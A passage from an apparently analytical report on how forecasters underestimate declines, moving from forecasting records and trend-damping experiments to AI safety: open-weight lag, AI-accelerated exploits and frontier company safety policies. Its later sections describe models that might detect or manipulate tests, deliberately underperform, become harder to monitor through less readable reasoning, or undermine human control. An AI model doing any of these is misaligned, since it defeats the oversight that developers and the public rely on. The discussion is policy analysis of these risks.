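Forecasters also erred in both directions on rising quantities. They underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of only 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. They overestimated carbon capture. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tons in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

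Participants underestimated change in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, whether the quantity was rising or falling. Only two of the quantities were falling, which is too few to settle whether declines are especially hard to predict, but the results give no sign that they are.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

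### Recessions, birthrates and solar costs

Economists have a much longer record of forecasting declines, and it looks poor. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), by An, Jalles and Loungani, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions, and the consensus forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the preceding year.

Part of this record is defensible. If the data cover every country in every year, recessions occurred in about 11% of cases (153 ÷ (63 × 23)). At that rate, a forecaster who predicts the most likely growth rate will nearly always predict a positive one, even while giving a recession a reasonable probability.

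Sempere describes a related problem with judging forecasters by their records. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years is 67% (0.98²⁰), and in that case someone who always said 0% will have a better score than someone who correctly said 2%. Forecasters who adjust to their scores may learn to ignore rare declines.

An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters usually knew a recession year would be worse than other years, but underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. The rarity of recessions doesn't excuse this error. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which suggests that they were slow to accept large changes in general.

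Birthrates are a better test of forecasts for a steady decline. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) presents successive United Nations projections for countries with falling birthrates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing soon, but birthrates kept falling much as before.

The error arose partly because the UN's main projections in the 2000s assumed that fertility in every country would eventually move toward 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's rate was about 1.2 in 2008, so the projections had to show it recovering. The actual rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. The decline may now have ended, as Alexander acknowledges, but the UN had been projecting that for many years.

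In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, the fastest implies at most 46%, and the actual rate gives about 80%.

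Many of the 2,905 projections came from the same few models run under different assumptions, so their errors were not independent. Even so, no combination of assumptions came close to the actual outcome.

Forecasters made the corresponding mistake about solar power installations, which were rising. Alexander describes how the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. The agency presents its scenarios as projections under stated policies, so some of the gap reflects policies that governments adopted later.

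The two errors are closely connected. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number produced has doubled. One doubling therefore lowers the cost to 80% of its starting level, and five doublings lower it to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anyone who expects installations to level off will also expect costs to level off. A tally of forecasting failures would include this mistake twice, as a missed rise in installations and a missed fall in costs.

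### Scarcity forecasts that came too early

Other forecasters have predicted declines that didn't happen, or that came much later than they expected. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to exhaust resources, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon on $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation. The metals, worth $1,000 in 1980, had lost about 58% of their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

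Simon was also lucky with the timing, because commodity prices were high in 1980. Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades. The bet is therefore poor evidence that metal prices always fall, though it is good evidence against the idea that population growth must raise them.

Simon argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it or switch to something else. Telephone companies, for example, moved from copper cable to glass fiber, although fiber would have won many customers on quality alone. Higher prices also make it profitable to explore for more of the material, recycle it, and open new mines. A forecaster who divides the known stock by the current rate of use ignores these responses.

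Oil forecasts have a more mixed history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and then declined for most of the next four decades, making his one of the best decline forecasts on record. But new methods of extracting oil from shale reversed the decline, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 level.

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much worse. He expected production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced roughly twice that in 2000, and production continued to grow. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), Campbell and Laherrère predicted that conventional oil production would begin to fall before 2010. Conventional production did roughly level off in the 2000s, but shale and other sources kept the total rising, so their forecast looks much better for conventional oil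 than for oil as a whole.

A shortage of copper or oil makes it profitable to find more or use a substitute. A fall in the cost of solar panels reinforces itself, because cheaper panels sell better and larger production lowers the cost again. Governments can respond to falling birthrates by paying people to have children, but this has seldom done much. Before predicting that a decline will continue, a forecaster should therefore ask whether people gain by stopping it. Among the AI quantities, public training text is the most like oil, since developers have already stretched the supply with better filtering and repeated use.

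### Warnings that change the outcome

People can also respond to the forecast itself. Sempere calls this a fixed-point problem, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a bad event has a probability r if nobody acts, and a published forecast of p leads people to reduce that probability by the fraction p. The forecast is right only if

p = r(1 − p), which gives p = r ÷ (1 + r).

If r, the original risk, is 60%, the only forecast that comes true is 37.5%. A forecaster who announces 60% will alarm people enough to cut the risk to 24%. If the forecaster then announces 24%, people will be reassured and the risk will rise to about 46%.

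The ozone layer is the best-known success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments signed a treaty in 1987 to limit these chemicals and later phased out nearly all of them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Someone who compared the early projections with today's ozone levels but ignored the treaty would conclude that the scientists had exaggerated.

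To credit a failed warning with preventing a decline, one has to show that people acted because of it. Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Deaths on that scale did not happen, largely because farmers adopted more productive wheat and rice. But researchers had started developing the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and farmers in India were already planting it when the book came out.

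Conditional questions help to a limited extent. In the survey of economists, respondents forecast growth and labor force participation assuming that the US would adopt none of six policies by the end of 2026, and again assuming that it would adopt exactly one. At most one of these conditions can come true, so the organizers will never be able to score the forecasts made under the others.

### Neglect of decline or neglect of continued change

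Alexander's main example of a trend that forecasters expected to level off too soon is a rising one. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to these measurements and predicted that growth would soon slow. The next model released scored well above their curve.

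A larger group made a similar error that spring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

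Alexander proposes a default for trends that nobody understands: expect them to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. The reasoning assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted p years, the chance that it ends within the next f years is

f ÷ (p + f).

If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, then p = 7 and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The formula treats rises and falls the same way, so a birthrate that has fallen for 20 years has an 80% chance of falling for at least five more.

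The assumption that we see a trend at a random point is doubtful, because people tend to notice a trend once it has become dramatic, which may be late. Falling quantities also have a limit that many rising ones lack. A share of income can't go below zero, so a forecaster has better grounds for expecting its decline to slow than for expecting revenue growth to slow. Alexander also picked these cases because they were embarrassing, and he doesn't count the times when a trend leveled off as forecasters expected.

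Forecasters sometimes expect too much change as well. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. But five of the seven numeric forecasts were too low, including a forecast of 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best model reached 82%.

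We can compare rises with falls by calculating the fraction of the actual change that forecasters expected, using logarithms so that the choice of unit doesn't matter. For solar costs, the average projection captured 16% of the change (ln 0.974 ÷ ln 0.85). The AI Digest forecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion, so they captured 66% of the change. The solar projections covered ten years and the revenue forecasts only one, so this gap may not mean that falls are much harder to predict. Some of the error in the revenue forecasts also came from an out-of-date starting figure.

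A fairer comparison would use the same forecasters, the same deadline and two related quantities that move in opposite directions. In the XPT, which comes closest, about 30 superforecasters predicted both the price of computing and the cost of the largest AI training run for the end of 2024. By 2023 the price of computing had already fallen below their median forecast and the cost of the largest run had risen above their median of $35 million, so they underestimated both changes.

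## Laboratory studies: how people forecast falling series

When people extend a graph by hand, they usually expect a steep trend to flatten. In several experiments they expected this more of falling trends than of rising ones, which is consistent with forecasters neglecting decline. But other experiments found no difference or the opposite pattern. Some of the evidence may also reflect a habit of guessing high rather than a belief that declines will stop.

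### The standard experiment

In the usual task, participants see a graph of past values, often described as a company's sales, and mark where they expect the next few points to fall. The researchers make the series by adding random noise to a line or curve, so they know exactly which future values the underlying trend implies.

Trend damping means forecasting that a trend will continue less steeply than it has so far. Suppose sales have been falling by 5 a month and now stand at 100. At that rate they will reach 60 in eight months, but someone who expects them to fall by only 3 a month will forecast 76. Damping makes forecasts too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. Only asymmetric damping, in which people damp falling trends more than rising ones, would show a particular difficulty with decline.

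Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compare three explanations of why people damp trends. In the first, people start from the last point on the graph and adjust for the trend, but not by enough. In the second, damping results from the experiment's design, because participants usually forecast many series and, when unsure about one, lean toward the average trend of the others. In the third, people have adapted to a world where trends fade. Populations, tumors and sales of new products often grow quickly at first and then slow as they approach a limit, so it makes sense to expect the same of a line on a graph.

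### Three experiments on why people damp trends

Harvey and Reimers ran their first experiment online and received 793 sets of data, of which they analyzed 662. Each participant saw 20 graphs with 50 past points and forecast the next eight. The points followed the curve

y = 50 + 300(x ÷ 50)ᵏ,

where x is time and y is the height in pixels. All the curves rose. With k below 1 the curve flattens over time, with k equal to 1 it is a straight line, and with k above 1 it gets steeper. One group saw a mixture of all three kinds, and the other saw only curves that got steeper.

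People damped most of the steepening curves, but on the flattest ones they forecast too large a rise, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. This is a problem for the first account, since someone who adjusts too little from the last point should never overshoot the trend. The results fit the second account better. Both groups saw two of the same curves, and the group whose other curves were steeper gave higher forecasts for those two. Noisier graphs made both kinds of error larger.

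The second experiment used straight lines, again all rising. The 299 participants were paid, with a bonus for the most accurate. The table shows some of the average slopes they forecast, in pixels per period.

| True slope | Other lines the person saw | Forecast slope, less noise | Forecast slope, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Shallow | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 3.0 | Shallow | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 3.0 | Steep | 3.03 | 3.51 |
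| 6.2 | Steep | 5.42 | 4.89 |

In their forecasts from the noisier graphs, people doubled the shallowest slope and reduced the steepest by about a fifth. If this also happens with falling series, people will overestimate slow declines and underestimate fast ones.

In the third experiment each person saw only one graph, so no other series could influence the forecast. The graph rose or fell and was labeled as profits or losses. People still damped the straight lines and the steepening curves, so the mixture of series in earlier experiments can't be the whole cause. They slightly overshot the flattening curves, which is further evidence against too little adjustment as the explanation. Harvey and Reimers favor the third account, that people have a sense of how steep trends usually are and pull their forecasts toward it from either side. Recent graphs influence this sense because they are part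 of a person's experience.

An older study they cite fits this conclusion. In 1983 Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from a table of rising prices. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less than the Canadians did.

The evidence for the third account is weaker than it looks. In the single-graph experiment, people overshot the flattening curves significantly only after Harvey and Reimers excluded participants with extreme forecasts. Among all 450 people who saw those curves, the effect was not significant. Without that effect, a mixture of the first two accounts would fit the results about as well as the third. Too little adjustment would explain the damping of single graphs, and the influence of other graphs would explain the overshooting in the first two experiments.

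A later experiment also suggests that forecasts depend partly on the starting point. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people a company's average monthly salary over about four years. The salary rose by about £21 a month, fell by the same amount, or stayed level. People damped both trends, but much less when the months appeared one at a time than when the whole graph appeared at once. On uninterrupted trends, seeing the months one by one, with earlier months still visible, raised the average forecast for the rising salary by about £245 and lowered it for the falling salary by about £212. These differences equal ten to twelve months of change, although everyone saw the same data. Kusev and colleagues suggest that people who see a whole graph start from its average, while those who watch it grow start from its latest value. Forecasters who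 follow an AI measure as each new figure comes out may therefore damp its trend less than those who look up its history once.

### Whether people damp falling series more

In a controlled comparison, O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1997, *Going up–going down*) found that people tended to expect falling series to reverse, but expected rising series to do so significantly less often.

Most such experiments used sales or prices, where a fall is bad news. Tumen and Boduroglu (2022) removed this context in *Judgmental Time Series Forecasting* by showing 120 people graphs with no title or vertical-axis label. Each graph had 12 points and either rose by 0.4 per period, fell by 0.4 or stayed flat, with some noise. A third of the participants saw line graphs, a third bars and a third separate points. Everyone forecast the values one and three periods ahead.

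Forecasts for the falling series had significantly larger errors than those for the rising series, both one and three periods ahead. Tumen and Boduroglu also measured how far each forecast was from the average of the past values. A forecast that followed the trend would be about 2.6 units from that average for one period ahead (6.5 × 0.4) and 3.4 units for three periods ahead (8.5 × 0.4).

| | Rising, one ahead | Falling, one ahead | Rising, three ahead | Falling, three ahead |
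|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying trend | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Line graph | 3.00 | 2.03 | 3.94 | 3.11 |
| Separate points | 2.92 | 2.04 | 3.75 | 3.09 |
| Bar graph | 2.42 | 1.70 | 3.04 | 2.22 |

With all three kinds of graph, forecasts for falling series stayed closer to the past average than forecasts for rising series did, which Tumen and Boduroglu interpret as asymmetric damping. On line graphs, however, people didn't damp the rising trend. Their forecasts went about 0.4 units beyond it, while forecasts for the falling series stopped about 0.6 units short. On line graphs, then, people guessed too high whether the series was rising, falling or flat.

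People who saw line graphs did not expect the decline to slow, either. Between the first and third periods, their forecasts for the falling series dropped by 1.08 units, when the trend implied 0.8. The forecasts started too high and then fell at least as steeply as the series had. Harvey and Reimers count an error as damping only if it grows with distance into the future, so this error does not qualify. With bar graphs, by contrast, forecasts for the falling series dropped by only 0.52 units between the same periods, and forecasts for the rising series rose by only 0.62.

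Contrary to the usual asymmetry, forecasts for straight lines in Harvey and Reimers's single-graph experiment fell short of the trend by more when it was rising than when it was falling. But the difference was in the average size of the error, not in how fast the error grew, so it may only show that these participants tended to guess low. Tumen and Boduroglu also cite a 2021 study by Ciccione and Dehaene in which people who saw similar data as unlabeled scatterplots overshot both rising and falling trends.

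Asymmetric damping is therefore a fairly common but not dependable finding. It is clearest in studies where the graph shows, or might seem to show, something like sales.

### Unfamiliarity, optimism and expected action

Misreading probably doesn't explain why people damp falling series more than rising ones. In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024), participants drew trend lines through scattered points, and their lines were too steep by almost the same amount for rising and falling trends (0.357 and 0.359). Tumen and Boduroglu's participants were also about equally accurate at estimating the averages of rising and falling series.

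Three other explanations remain. People may trust falling series less because they are less familiar with them. They may be optimistic. Or they may expect someone to intervene, since a company will try to reverse a fall in sales but not a rise. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Graph with no labels | Losses instead of profits | Something nobody can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
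| Falling series are unfamiliar | People damp falls more | People damp falls more | People damp falls more |
| Optimism | No difference | People damp rises more | People damp the unwelcome direction more |
| Expected action | No difference | People damp rises more | No difference |

Tumen and Boduroglu's graphs didn't identify the quantity plotted, so participants couldn't know whether a high value was good. This weakens the second and third explanations. But the horizontal axis was labeled "Period", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made some people imagine sales. Ciccione and Dehaene's graphs had no such label and produced no asymmetry, as one would expect if imagined sales caused it.

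In Harvey and Reimers's third experiment, forecasts were higher when the graph was labeled as profits than when it was labeled as losses. Unfamiliarity with falling series can't explain this difference, which supports optimism or expected action as the explanation. The effect was small, averaging about 2.5 pixels, compared with the six pixels by which the straight lines rose or fell each period. Harvey and Reimers slightly favor optimism as the explanation, because they had earlier found the same effect of labels on series with no trend to reverse. They suggest repeating the experiment with something undesirable that nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions.

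Optimism would make people expect too small a fall in something they value, such as human review of AI's work, and too large a fall in something they want to decline, such as the price of computing. But in the forecast records, people underestimated the falls in computing and solar prices, which most buyers welcomed. Unfamiliarity or ordinary damping fits those errors better than optimism does.

Expecting people to act against a decline is different because it can be a good reason to forecast a smaller decline, as it would have been for US oil production. It would be a mistake to assume they will act where nobody is measuring the decline or has a reason to stop it.

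### The case for damping

Participants in these experiments are wrong to damp trends only because the researchers' artificial trends never end, as real trends often do. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a trend-damping statistical method on 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition. It was more accurate than similar methods that extended the trend in a straight line, especially for long-range forecasts. Harvey and Reimers report that a comparison on 3,003 series from a later competition confirmed this.

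In its standard form, the method forecasts the value h periods ahead as

latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step is smaller than the one before. For the sales that stood at 100 and were falling by 5 a month, a φ of 0.9 gives a forecast of about 74 after eight months, compared with 60 for the straight line. The person who guessed 76 was close to what a good statistical method might have produced.

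The review *Forecasting* (2020) supports this defense by noting that adjusting too little may be appropriate in practice. Harvey and Reimers add that damping helps more when a series is noisy, and people do damp noisy series more. Many measures of AI are noisy and have only a few data points, so a forecaster has good reason to damp them.

This defense supports damping in general but not asymmetric damping. The formula treats a rise and a fall of the same size identically, so its success gives no reason to expect falls to fade sooner. That success is also an average, so a forecaster who damps every trend may do well overall and still be badly wrong about the few that continue for decades, as the fall in solar costs did.

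### From artificial graphs to AI forecasts

None of the experiments described here involved forecasting a decline in AI. The series were short and artificial, the forecasts covered only the next one to eight points, and most participants were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task. People who forecast AI usually know a lot about it and have days or weeks to think. They may also hold strong views about where AI is going, which could affect their forecasts much more than the shape of a graph.

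The few results on professionals are mixed. Feddersen's *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies of people who adjust companies' statistical forecasts. At a British pharmaceutical company, managers' large downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while their upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. This is consistent with the managers being optimistic. But a 1990 study found that security analysts' forecasts of company earnings were too extreme, the reverse of damping. Tumen and Boduroglu cite a 1993 study in which financial experts were more likely than other people to predict that a trend in stock prices would reverse.

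How people misjudge a typical decline may also depend on how it is plotted. A price that halves every year goes from 100 to 50, 25 and 12.5, so on an ordinary graph the curve flattens. Harvey and Reimers's participants slightly overshot flattening curves, which suggests that people would forecast too large a fall. On a logarithmic scale the same price is a steep straight line, and people would probably forecast too small a fall. The experiments don't show which error to expect from someone who has seen the price in both forms, or only as a table of numbers.

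The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that forecasters underestimate steep declines, but it is only modest evidence that they forecast declines worse than growth. A better test would give experienced AI forecasters real series with the names removed, and show half of the forecasters each graph upside down.

### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters now consult language models, which could pass on human errors or add new ones. In the available tests, models tend to overestimate how much recent movements will continue. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's stock forecasts gave too much weight to recent returns, as people's forecasts do. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same tendency. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues showed models graphs of a series that drifts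 back toward its average after each disturbance. Smaller models expected disturbances to last longer than they did, while larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were close to correct. These models are well behind today's best, and none of the three studies was designed to compare rising trends with falling ones.

The title of Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, suggests a closer connection. They gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. If s is the first answer and f the second, both in percent, the score is

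s − (100 − f) = s + f − 100.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 (10.0), had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant lowered the scores in all five pairs of Qwen models tested and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models.

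But the formula does not measure optimism, because it treats success and failure alike. A model scores 10 whether it answers 60% for success and 50% for failure or the reverse. A model that is almost certain of success, at 99% and 1%, scores zero. A positive score shows only that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize this when they note that one model, GPT-5.4-mini, overestimated the chances of both good and bad outcomes.

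Language models show a similar lean toward "yes" on real forecasting questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, partly because each model's error is measured against the same outcome. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their answers reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, since (1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.85, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent.

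A model with this tendency to answer too high could overestimate or underestimate a decline, depending on how the question is worded. It will tend to answer too high if asked for the probability that the open-weight lag will be under three months at the end of 2028. It will also answer too high if the question is whether the lag will be three months or more, which makes the decline seem less likely. One remedy is to ask both questions and average the first answer with 100 minus the second. If the answers are 60% and 50%, the combined forecast of a lag under three months is 55%.

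## Plans and incidents: what ignoring decline costs safety work

The argument that neglecting decline harms AI safety work relies on company policies, security incidents and reasoning, none of which measures the harm. An incident may show that defenders had too little time, but rarely whether a better forecast would have made them start sooner. The policies are more informative about the future because they list the conditions under which companies will act. Most of those conditions concern rising capability.

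### The adaptation buffer

When a leading company builds a model that could help attackers, others usually need some months to make an equally capable model freely available. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

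Toner argues that such controls can't work indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Defenders should therefore use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm from a given amount of spread.

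A simple formula shows how the open-weight lag affects defenders. Let D be the months they need to deploy a defense, s the months that pass between the capability's first appearance and the start of their work, and L the lag. The period of exposure, when attackers have the capability and the defense is not yet ready, is

E = s + D − L,

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the defense takes six months. If the lag is 12 months, defenders who start at once finish with six months to spare. If the lag is four months, they finish two months late, even if they forecast the lag correctly. A bad forecast adds to the exposure by leading defenders to start later. Defenders who expect a lag of 12 months can wait six months and still expect to finish on time. If the lag turns out to be four months, the exposure lasts eight months, six of them because of the delay.

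| When work starts | Exposure if the lag is 12 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the capability appears | None | None | None |
| As soon as the capability appears | None | None | 2 months |
| Six months after the capability appears | None | 5 months | 8 months |

Work can start before a capability appears if people can clearly see it coming. Toner therefore recommends better forecasts of specific dangerous capabilities, such as trials of how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. She also supports limited measures to delay wide availability. In August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, took a small step of this kind by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).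 In the example, two more weeks of delay would cut the two months of exposure to about six weeks.

Among other things, the formula does not account for half-finished defenses, which may stop some attacks, or for attackers who may misuse closed models before any open-weight model catches up. Toner also concedes that the buffer could be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models the public already has much better at hacking, leaving no lag to forecast. She does not expect the approach to help much against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience adapting to that danger.

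### Less time for defenders

An old estimate of the lag could mislead. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. A defense that takes six months would have fitted within the earlier lag but might not fit within the more recent one. AISI concluded that cyber defenders have only a "short window to prepare" before today's leading capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

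That window closes permanently. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for copies that other people run, and users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Lower prices may also widen access. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

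Defenders also rely on a shorter interval, between the publication of a security fix and the first attack that exploits the flaw. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches all their users, and attackers can study the fix to build an exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 did this cheaply and reliably for a popular web browser, before the fixes reached users. The controls that Z.ai strengthened during its two-week delay apparently did not prevent this.

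A release schedule can become unsafe without changing. Suppose a fix for a flaw takes 14 days to reach users, and attackers once needed 30 days to exploit the flaw, which gave users a margin of 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same schedule leaves users exposed for 12 days. The software maker could have tracked its own delivery times perfectly and still missed the problem, because only the attackers' time fell.

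Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they repair it, but this practice may be losing its value too. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public fix. A rumor may therefore be enough to defeat an embargo.

Signs of the same change also appear outside experiments. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that some experts called October 2026 "Black October" because it had so many serious incidents and warnings.

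These incidents are good evidence that defenders have less time, but weak evidence that poor forecasting is to blame. AI might have sped up attacks just as much if everyone had predicted it. To connect an incident with a missed decline, one would need to know how much time the defender's earlier plan assumed, and have some reason to think that expecting less time would have changed the plan.

### What makes AI companies act

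Companies' safety policies put some assumptions in writing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. That version was still the newest on September 23, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

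The table sorts the conditions in these two policies by what has to change.

| What changes | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable | Models could help make chemical or biological weapons, replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Models could help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, or could speed up or automate AI research |
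| People rely on AI more | Heavily used systems could plausibly carry out sabotage | No separate threshold |
| Oversight becomes weaker | No minimum level; Anthropic reports noteworthy changes in its safeguards | A model could get around basic oversight |
| Reasoning becomes harder to read | No minimum level | No minimum level |
| Tests become less reliable | No minimum level | Google reviews its policy early if it has reason to doubt the policy's adequacy |

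OpenAI's policy also starts from capability. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) focuses on three areas of frontier capability, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal compliance, adds risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

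Google's threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" comes closest to a trigger for declining oversight. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google describes this as an ability of the model, but an unchanged model could also reach the threshold if basic oversight got worse. Once a model reaches it, Google assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if necessary. Its example is monitoring the chain of thought, which would work less well if models' reasoning became harder to read, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

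Google's rule for reassessing new versions of a model is less sensitive to decline. Google considers another full assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. A version that was no more capable but harder to monitor would not meet the capability condition. Yet if a monitor caught 60% of bad actions instead of 90%, four times as many would get through (40% instead of 10%).

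This gap may matter less in practice than it appears to. Astra was harder to monitor and more capable than its predecessor, so a capability trigger would have prompted a new assessment anyway. Google also says it may revise its safety arguments after release if monitoring turns up new information.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be restated as a fall in the share of work that needs people. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Models could take over 90% of the researchers' work without meeting that condition. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. This second condition could be met sooner.

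Both companies recognize that tests may become less reliable. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for sabotage risk, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the same problem and on deliberate underperformance. But neither company's policy sets a level at which it would stop trusting a test.

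A shorter open-weight lag can even loosen the requirements. When Google decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker protection. If they do, releasing one more such model adds little risk. This reasoning works for a single release, but it will apply more often as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic allows a similar argument but must describe how its competitors compare. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

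Google also relies on society's ability to adapt when it recommends how well companies should protect models that could greatly help with cyberattacks. It judges that the highest security levels are probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defenses and social adaptation could follow a theft, but it does not say how long that adaptation would take. Thieves would have the stolen model immediately, so defenders could not count on the usual lag.

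Adding triggers for decline would accomplish little unless they led to action. GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The company now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

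### Expiry dates, measurements and minimum levels

A safety argument could have an expiry date, after which the company would have to renew the argument or restrict the model. The company could base the date on the rate of decline. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts, the argument requires at least 75%, and the catch rate is falling by 2.5 percentage points a month. The argument would hold for (90 − 75) ÷ 2.5, or six months.

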